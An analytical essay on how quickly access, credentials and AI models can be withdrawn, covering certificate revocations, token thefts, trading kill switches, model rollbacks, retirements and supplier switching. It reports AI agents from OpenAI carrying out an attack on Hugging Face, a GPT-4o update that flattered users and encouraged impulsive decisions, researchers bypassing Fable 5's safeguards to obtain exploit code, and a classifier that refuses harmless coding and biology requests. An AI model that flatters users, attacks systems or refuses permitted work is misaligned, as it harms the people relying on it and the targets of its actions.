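Academics with no such product to sell had already found a similar pattern after Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that became public on 7 April 2014. The bug let attackers read parts of a server's memory without leaving a trace, possibly including the private key that proves a website's identity. So every affected site had to fix the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes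 and colleagues used roughly weekly scans of the internet to check which sites did this, following 628,692 certificates belonging to the million most popular websites.

Three weeks after the announcement, owners had not replaced over 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked over 87%. Of the certificates that owners did replace, 60% were still valid. Daily revocations rose as much as 40-fold but fell sharply at weekends. The delay came from people who had to decide to act or who were off work at the weekend, since the certificate authorities had updated over 95% of their revocation lists within the previous day.

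Three weeks is much shorter than GitGuardian's four years, so some of those owners may have acted later. The study is still stronger evidence on whether owners knew they needed to act, because Heartbleed was public and the advice was to act at once, whereas GitGuardian can't be sure that an owner knew about a leak. Fear of outages also explains less here, because a site that has already installed its new certificate has little reason to keep the old one valid. Dumitraș (2014), one of the study's authors, thinks many administrators didn't understand why replacing a certificate without revoking the old one was unsafe.

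Revoking a certificate did not always protect the site. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* reports that owners revoked and replaced more than 30,000 certificates but kept the same private key, so a thief who had the key could impersonate the site under the new certificate. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* explains that Google's Chrome did not by default check whether most certificates were still valid, and relied on its own list of the most important revocations. A revocation works only if the program that receives the credential checks for it. Marlow has the same problem if its bank honors a cancellation at once but its mail service checks for cancelled tokens only once a day.

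Mass revocation can also be incomplete. When the certificate authority Let's Encrypt published a list of three million certificates for revocation, 297,000 of those that *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) covers were never revoked, but they expired during the study's first round of measurements.

### Drift: a fast cancellation after a slow discovery

In 2025, companies had to revoke an AI agent's credentials on a large scale because hackers had stolen them, though the agent was not at fault. The agent was Drift, a Salesloft chat agent that answered visitors on corporate websites. Many customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and customer records. The hackers stole the tokens that made this connection work.

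*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, according to Google's investigation, the data theft began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's connection to Salesforce. *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected.

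The revocation was impressively fast: Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue that day, so the two companies apparently cut off hundreds of customers' connections in less than a day. They could do this because the tokens belonged to one application and customers didn't have to act one by one. But detection took at least twelve days, and the known thefts had ended before the companies cancelled any tokens.

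It was also incomplete. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. By 28 August Google had established that the hackers also held tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, nineteen days after the hackers had used them. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

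The hackers also searched the stolen data for other credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud services. Cancelling Drift's tokens didn't disable those, so each customer had to find and replace the ones in its own records. Customers may have been slow to see the need. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that in its 20 August announcement, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen.

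### Stop buttons in trading and in law

Financial firms have dealt with runaway software for longer than users of AI agents have. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new trading code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server started running again and kept sending orders, millions in all, while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

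Knight's staff knew something was wrong, but they had no quick way to stop the orders without first understanding the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the old code there too. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as an alarm.

Rules require trading firms to prepare for this. Under the US rule, which the Commission found Knight had broken, brokers must have automatic controls that reject orders above preset financial limits, even if nobody has noticed a fault. The European Union's 2017 technical standards for algorithmic trading require a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for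 each order.

This requires the firm to be able to cancel orders already waiting at somebody else's exchange, which is where Marlow's Tuesday payment was waiting, as well as stop its own program. It works because exchanges accept cancellations and record who placed each order. It doesn't cover completed trades, so Knight would still have owned the shares it had bought by mistake.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Requiring a safe state is useful because stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave problems behind. But the article doesn't specify what should happen to jobs in another company's queue. It also covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, which probably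 excludes an agent that pays invoices. The requirement doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

Buyers depend on the stop controls that developers offer and document. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by academic researchers, found some autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them. On certain business platforms, the only documented option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. An undocumented control may still exist, but Marlow's administrator would have to find it during an emergency.

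### Noticing too late

Even a perfect stop button doesn't help until someone has a reason to press it. For example, an attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident.

OpenAI therefore took about nine days from the start of the attack to learn that its agents were responsible. The victim had made the attack public four days before OpenAI found out. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

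## How quickly can a developer roll back or withdraw a model?

OpenAI had noticed a problem much sooner in April 2025, when the fault was in how ChatGPT spoke to its hundreds of millions of users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a day-by-day account. On Thursday 24 April, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and by Friday everyone had it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy.

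By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong with its ChatGPT update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the harm because it didn't require changing the model. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that on Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the old version back and paying subscribers were still waiting for it.

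The whole episode lasted about five days, and the detection lag took up roughly three of them.

### Why the April 2025 rollback was cheap

OpenAI didn't need anyone's cooperation to roll back the GPT-4o update, because ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls and its users hold no copy of the model. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024, so changing versions was routine. The version it restored had been serving the same users a week earlier, and nobody had had time to build much around the new one. After the rollback, users got better answers through the same interface.

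OpenAI was also willing to act, because ridicule on social media had left it little reason to defend the update. A fault that users enjoyed in private might have lasted longer, and tests before the launch suggest that many users did enjoy this one.

### How the fault got past the tests

To train an update, OpenAI has the model write responses, rates them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had looked useful individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first statement, gives a simpler explanation, which is that the developers focused too much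 on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other people's. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

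The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's sycophancy. The test and the new reward signal both treated users' approval as a sign of quality, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. A few people correctly suspected a problem before the launch, so the early detection that Narayanan and Kapoor count on did partly happen, but OpenAI had no rule that let a suspicion stop a release. The company has since said that it will block launches over behavior problems even when the metrics look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

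### What the rollback left behind

OpenAI admits that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a person on Reddit who said that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medication. The rollback did nothing for that person unless they asked again, and even then they might have trusted the first answer more than the second.

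ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a million of them made a serious decision because of the flattering version, that would be 500 people, though this rate is invented and nobody knows the real one. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions trying to find or warn these people. Marlow can at least ask its vendor to return a mistaken payment, because the bank has a record of it.

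### Later rollbacks

A decline in quality can be harder to recognize than flattery. In spring 2026, Anthropic struggled to identify one in Claude Code, its coding agent, after three separate changes made the product worse. Anthropic writes that it began investigating complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Because each change affected different users at different times, the overall effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

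InfoQ (2026) describes two of the faults. One was a bug that deleted Claude's record of its own reasoning at every turn of a conversation, instead of only once after an idle period. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The other was a system prompt instruction, added on 16 April, to keep final responses to 100 words or less. It had passed weeks of internal testing, but broader tests during the investigation found that it lowered quality by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Deleting a sentence from a system prompt is about as easy as a rollback can get, but someone first had to discover that the sentence was harmful. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April as modest compensation.

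Faults can also occur in the software that runs a model. In an August 2025 notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that a faulty upgrade of this software had degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. Anthropic reversed the upgrade, then found that an older model had the same problem and had to reverse it there too.

Developers also roll back changes for reasons unrelated to faults of this kind. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router that sent each question to whichever model suited it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the company later removed the router for free users and those on its $5 subscription, who now got the fastest and cheapest model of the series by default. The release note is dated 11 December. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest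 Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting. If that is right, the rollback saved OpenAI money, while users with difficult questions lost automatic access to a stronger model.

A developer can also try to correct a model's manner by releasing an update instead of rolling back, but the update can make the model worse in other ways. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. According to Infobae, OpenAI's safety report of the same day showed that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks before on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its score on OpenAI's test of mental health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68. Rolling back would have restored the higher score but also the flattery, because a rollback undoes an update's improvements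 along with its faults.

### Three days of Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5 on the same day, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cybersecurity. On Friday the US government ordered it to suspend access to both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the arrival of the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. (The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had begun months earlier over other matters.)

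The order covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those employed by Anthropic, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't establish nationality. A business customer may also use one API key for thousands of people, including its own customers, whom Anthropic doesn't know. Cutting off only foreign nationals would have required nationality records that nobody had made, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

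The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for evaluating users' nationality. Such controls might make the next suspension narrower, but they would require collecting identity details from every user in advance, even though another order may never come.

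One customer lost access to Fable 5 four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the US government's letter ordering the suspension. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a post named after Anthropic's announcement, describes a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm and the first failure at 9:59. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later. The interval also includes whatever time Anthropic needed to read the order, take advice and decide, so the technical work may have taken much less time.

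Failed requests returned an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. All of Anthropic's other models kept working. Opus 4.8 was a good fallback for most purposes, because every customer had managed without Fable 5 until Tuesday. Suppose Marlow had moved its invoice agent to Fable 5 on Wednesday. The agent would have stopped on Friday night, because the service refused requests and didn't pass them on to Opus 4.8. An employee could have restored Tuesday's agent by changing the model's name in the settings. Marlow would probably not have dismissed anyone or rewritten its procedures to suit the new model within three days. A customer that had bought access for work only Fable 5 could do would have been worse off.

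Restoring Fable 5 took far longer than removing it. The model had been in use for three days when it was suspended, and it was then unavailable for more than eighteen. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it tested less capable models and found that they could do the same. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers, though the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer.

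The model also came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic concedes flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days about restricted coding and refusals of basic biology questions. It also describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Customers therefore had little reason to plan for such a suspension before June 2026, but have more reason to do so now.

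### The attempt to retire GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to withdraw GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, after it had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. GPT-5 replaced it, and most users could no longer choose the old model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes the response as "a product and trust crisis". People complained of losing models they had used as therapists and friends. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

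Withdrawing GPT-4o was technically no harder than the rollback in April, because OpenAI still controlled the servers, had both models and could switch between them at will. The resistance came from users, and two studies examined their posts under the hashtag #keep4o.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read and coded all of them. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence, such as a creative business that used GPT-4o as a partner and lost it without notice. About 27% described an emotional bond. Some users had named the model and saw it as a particular companion that could not exist on another model, so moving to a competitor made no sense to them. Lai found few accounts of anyone doing so.

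Lai also found that 52% of the 31 posts that described the loss with words such as "forced" or "imposed" demanded rights, choice or consent, compared with about 15% of the rest. The sample is very small, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. It fits the general complaint, which was as much about how OpenAI removed the model as about the removal itself.

The larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), also covers the final retirement. Wu collected 61,846 posts published between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 28% said no equivalent alternative existed, and 11% cited personalized support or a shared working history. Only about 2% of all the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about switching to something else. A language model classified the posts, and Wu has so far published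 reliability checks only for the reasons, based on a sample of 200 posts.

Both studies describe protesters, who may have little in common with ChatGPT's other users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. OpenAI (2026) stated in its retirement notice of 29 January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That share of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025 would be half a million people. The percentage may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users.

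*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models on 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each. All three scored almost the same on empathy, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. This is only weak evidence against the claim that users lost a warmer model. An automated judge did the scoring, using the researchers' own commercial tool. They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of the model that replaced GPT-4o in August. The scripted conversations also started with no prior history, whereas the users who protested had months of history with GPT-4o.

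### The second attempt

OpenAI left GPT-4o available for six more months. But Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. The people most attached to GPT-4o had therefore already lost some access to it.

In the January notice, OpenAI said some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust it, and that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after fifteen days' notice and 641 days in service. Posting under #keep4o reached its highest level, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time.

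OpenAI let business, enterprise and education customers keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers had. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement for later models, which lets enterprise and education workspaces turn on selected older models for a limited transition period.

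Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but not the version that ChatGPT users remembered. Wu points out that OpenAI removed the regularly updated ChatGPT version from the API on 17 February, and that the newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024. A user could therefore pay for API access to GPT-4o and get a model that behaves differently.

Retirements have since become routine. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December under a general policy of retiring models two generations old. Users have again objected, and one called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research. A known schedule lets a company like Marlow test each replacement in advance, though the company has to do this several times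 a year.

### Time in use, fallbacks and who pays

| Withdrawal | Earlier use | What took over | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days before OpenAI recognized the fault | The version from the week before | OpenAI changed its release tests |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Opus 4.8 and other existing models | Fable 5 returned with stricter screening |
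| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 451 days | GPT-5, released the same day | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 641 days | GPT-5.2, which most users had already adopted | GPT-4o stayed retired |

How hard a model is to withdraw seems to depend more on how well users know the replacement than on how long they have used the old model. The February withdrawal followed a longer period of use than the one in August, but it was no harder. In April 2025 OpenAI returned people to a model they knew, and Fable 5's customers could return to models they had used earlier that week. In August OpenAI moved people to a model that nobody outside the company had used day to day. By February most users had spent months with the newer models while the old one was still available, so they could move one task at a time.

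Long use still matters, because it gives people time to build routines and attachments that a replacement has to match. But four withdrawals by two companies are too few to separate its effect from that of other differences between them, such as the amount of notice. Low usage in February also doesn't prove that the people who had stopped using GPT-4o found it easy to leave. Some may have given up on it because ChatGPT kept switching them to another model.

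The burden fell mostly on people who had no say in the decision. OpenAI did the work of the April rollback, but anyone who had acted on bad advice had to live with the result. The US government decided to suspend Fable 5, and Anthropic and its customers bore the disruption. A developer may even benefit from retiring a model. OpenAI says that removing old models frees computing power for newer ones, while its users have to relearn how to work. If OpenAI had counted only its own expenses in August 2025, withdrawing GPT-4o would have looked like a saving. The protest made some of the users' loss OpenAI's problem too. Customers lose no established routine when a developer stops a model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

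Keeping a popular model in service can also harm people if its replacement is safer. In one of Keeman and Keeman's scenarios, in which a minor talks about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognizing the crisis during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8 in that conversation. The newer model did worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional, so the comparison doesn't settle which was safer overall. OpenAI had put GPT-4o back in service in August 2025 because users wanted it. That November, a member of its technical staff wrote, in a post that Wu quotes, that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model".

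## How often do organizations switch AI suppliers?

OpenAI decided when its customers stopped using GPT-4o. A customer can also leave a model by choice and take its work to another supplier. If many customers did this without trouble, it would be good evidence that a supplier's authority is cheap to revoke. The figures are hard to interpret, partly because people use the word "switching" for four different moves:

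- Upgrading means taking a newer model from the same supplier. Marlow changes the model's name in its agent's settings and keeps the contract.
- Adding a supplier means signing a second contract. Marlow sends some invoices to another company's model, and the original supplier keeps all its access.
- Switching, in the strict sense, means moving most of the work to another supplier.
- Stopping means ending the use of AI for the task, so that people or ordinary software process the invoices again.

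Marlow tests whether it can take authority away from a supplier only when it switches suppliers or stops using one. An upgrade leaves the supplier with all the authority it had. Adding a supplier grants more authority, including another access key that somebody must remember to cancel.

### What usage records show

The best data on how businesses use models come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They measured use in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write and that suppliers charge for. One of their two sources was OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single interface. They collected its published usage figures for 2025. The other was Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, whose records show how much each business customer used each model on each day from July 2023 to June 2025. (Two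 of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and a third works partly for Amazon.)

Upgrading is common and often fast. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. Demirer and colleagues also compared usage just before and after launches, and found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family took demand mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models. Other events in the same days could distort this comparison. People using models for trivia or marketing were slower to upgrade and had not yet moved to the latest version of their favorite.

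The Azure records are the best evidence on using several models at once. The share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than 50% two years later. But most firms using at least two models in June 2025 gave more than 90% of their usage to one, so fewer than one in four of all firms gave even a tenth of their usage to anything besides their main model. The fall is therefore weak evidence that many firms were building an alternative. Demirer and colleagues think most of the firms using several models were experimenting.

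The records count models, though, and OpenAI made the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a firm with two models probably got both from OpenAI. The records could also omit a second supplier, since a firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use only GPT-4o. So they can't show how many firms had a second supplier, or how many could have relied on one.

Switching is even harder to measure, because a supplier can lose market share without losing any customers. Suppose it handles 50 out of every 100 tokens, and new customers then bring another 25 tokens, all to a rival. The supplier's share falls to 40% although every customer has stayed. Suppliers' shares of OpenRouter's tokens changed quickly in 2025. Anthropic's peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's rose above 40% by the middle of it. Both shares fell when xAI gained a large one after releasing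 a coding model in late August. xAI's gain may have come from new use rather than switching, because Demirer and colleagues found that its model succeeded without immediately drawing use away from other models.

OpenRouter's customers can also switch suppliers unusually easily. Many are young companies building apps, and they pay OpenRouter partly to make models interchangeable. A cautious bank, or a plumbing company with one AI agent, would probably switch less often. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter's data covers just under 1% of the market for running language models.

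Neither dataset follows individual customers from one supplier to another, so the evidence on switching has to come from surveys. In its mid-2025 market update, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures reported that 11% of the teams it asked had changed vendors in the past year. Six times as many, 66%, had upgraded with their existing vendor, and 23% had made no change. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and benefits if people believe that a leading supplier keeps its customers.

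Usage records can't show which customers have stopped using AI, because tokens that disappear from Azure may have reappeared on another cloud. A 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. Many of these initiatives were probably trials, since the average organization had scrapped 46% of its trial projects before they reached production. Trials are easy to end because the people who did the work before are usually still doing it, so the survey is weak evidence that organizations can easily stop using AI in production.

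### What has to change when a model changes

Even an upgrade can take some work. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 and several related models in its API on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's documentation, explains that requests naming these models will then return an error. Most programs need only a new model name, but others also use settings that have changed. For example, the replacements don't offer GPT-5's "minimal" reasoning option. One replacement requires programs that use tools to send their requests through a different interface. Any version of GPT-5 that a customer has fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples, will stop working the same day.

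The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a calendar compiled on 13 November, listed GPT-6.1 Sol as the successor to GPT-5. By early December the recommended successor was GPT-6.2 Sol. A customer that had started testing in November might have had to start again.

Google instead planned to send Gemini 2.5 Pro requests automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. This avoids an interruption, but a model that Marlow may never have tested would then handle its payments.

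Higher prices are a minor problem for a company of Marlow's size. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per token read and two and a half times as much per token written. If each invoice requires reading 10,000 tokens and writing 1,000, Marlow's monthly bill for 1,200 invoices would rise from $5.40 to $18 at the listed prices, which is still far less than paying someone for an hour or two of work.

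Switching suppliers involves everything in the table below. Many suppliers and intermediaries accept requests in the same format, but this removes only part of the work.

| What changes | Example at Marlow | What a compatible interface saves |
|---|---|---|
| Request format | The code that sends invoices to the model | Most of the rewriting |
| Prompts | Instructions written to prevent the old model's mistakes | Nothing |
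| Tool connections | Links to the accounts system, mailbox and bank | Some rewriting; the new model may still use the tools differently |
| Tests | Last month's 1,200 invoices | Work in running them; somebody still has to judge the results |
| Security approval | Checks on who can read the invoices and where they are stored | Nothing |
| Stored context | Notes on vendors that the supplier keeps | Little, unless Marlow can export them |
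| Staff habits | Knowing which of the agent's answers to doubt | Nothing |

Prompts illustrate the problem. Over a year, Marlow's staff may have added 30 sentences to the agent's instructions, each after the agent made a mistake. The same 30 sentences could be given to a rival's model, but some would correct mistakes that model doesn't make, and none would address the mistakes that only it makes.

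Testing finds common errors but can miss rare ones. If, on 24 of the 1,200 invoices, the new model's result differed from what Marlow had paid, an employee could review them in under two and a half hours, at six minutes each. A fault that affects one invoice in 5,000 has about a 79% chance of not appearing in the test. It would then occur about once every four months at Marlow's volume, after Marlow had judged the switch a success.

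How easily a customer can move stored context to another supplier depends on where it is kept. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article about coding tools, lists prompts, project rules, tests and memory among the things that can tie a customer to one supplier. OpenAI scheduled its Agent Builder, its dashboard for tests and part of its API for prompts to close on 30 November 2026. Customers who relied on these had to move their work elsewhere even if they were happy with OpenAI's models.

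### The comparison with cloud hosting

Businesses rarely change cloud providers, the companies that host their data and software. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that less than 1% of customers switch each year. More customers use several providers at once, but even large ones generally concentrate their spending on one.

The CMA did not simply infer from this that leaving is expensive. It found that providers charge egress fees, which customers pay to transfer their data to another provider, and that these weigh most on small customers and those with a lot of stored data. It also found technical barriers. Providers' services have different features and interfaces, and staff who know one cloud may lack the skills for another. Many customers told it, in effect, that moving wasn't worth it. (According to Steptoe's *UK Competition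 and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*, Amazon and Microsoft have since agreed to act on the fees and on making their services work together.)

Access to a model is different because the supplier doesn't have to store the customer's data or run its programs. Marlow's own software can send an invoice with instructions, receive an answer, and save the result on Marlow's server. Marlow then has little data to transfer, so egress fees hardly matter. Some models are also available through several clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, so a customer may be able to try it without finding a new cloud provider. The cloud figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a customer who only sends requests. It becomes a better guide as the supplier takes over storing the data, providing the tools and running the agent.

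### Customers may stay because they are satisfied

Suppose a rival's model would save a company called Marlow $2,000 a year, but Marlow stays with its current supplier because moving would take $10,000 of work. A second company could move for $500 but stays because it likes its current model and sees nothing better. The two companies look the same in a table of switching rates, although revoking the supplier's authority would be much harder for Marlow.

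Prices offer one way to tell them apart. Demirer and colleagues found that models with published weights cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores on standard tests. The cheaper models still accounted for only 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. *State of AI* (2026), a study made with OpenRouter, likewise found little relation between a model's price and its use. OpenRouter has an interest in how people see this market because it charges customers a percentage of what they spend, but the two results agree.

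The difficulty of switching is a poor explanation for this, because OpenRouter's customers have already removed one of the main technical obstacles. Demirer and colleagues suggest that test scores may miss real differences in quality, or that customers worry about privacy, brand and support. Customers with small bills also have less to gain from switching. A 90% discount would save Marlow about $16 a month on its $18 bill, which wouldn't pay for reviewing the 24 disputed invoices.

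Teams that upgrade to a newer model from the same supplier may have to adjust their prompts and repeat their tests, as they would if they switched suppliers. If that work were the main obstacle to switching, teams would probably avoid upgrades too, but judging by Menlo's figures, most don't seem to. They are more likely to stay because of something an upgrade doesn't affect, such as the contract, the security approval or their satisfaction with the supplier. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a newer model from the same family probably needs fewer adjustments than a rival's, and some teams have to upgrade when their old model is retired.

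Customers who have to leave a supplier show more about how hard switching is than those who choose to, because they must do the work of moving even if they are satisfied. The Pentagon became such a customer in 2026, when it ordered the removal of Claude. A supplier can also force a customer out by ending the relationship.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers use models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor.

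OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. It proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, which it described as the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, it would keep existing models available but supply no new ones.

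Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI as a supplier. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, who put OpenAI's models at about 5% of user traffic. He had an obvious reason to reassure his customers, but they could still connect to OpenAI with their own API keys or reach its models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

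The 5% figure is an average across all of the tool's users. A programmer who worked only with OpenAI's models would have had to replace all of them or set up another connection. Popular AI warned that a personal key would not restore every feature, because several depended on access through Cursor itself.

In the end, OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. It extended access on 12 November and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new deadline. On 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX to keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement covers all GPT-6 models, including the most capable, Astra. OpenAI says the agreement also strengthens protections on how SpaceX and its customers may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has published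 the financial terms.

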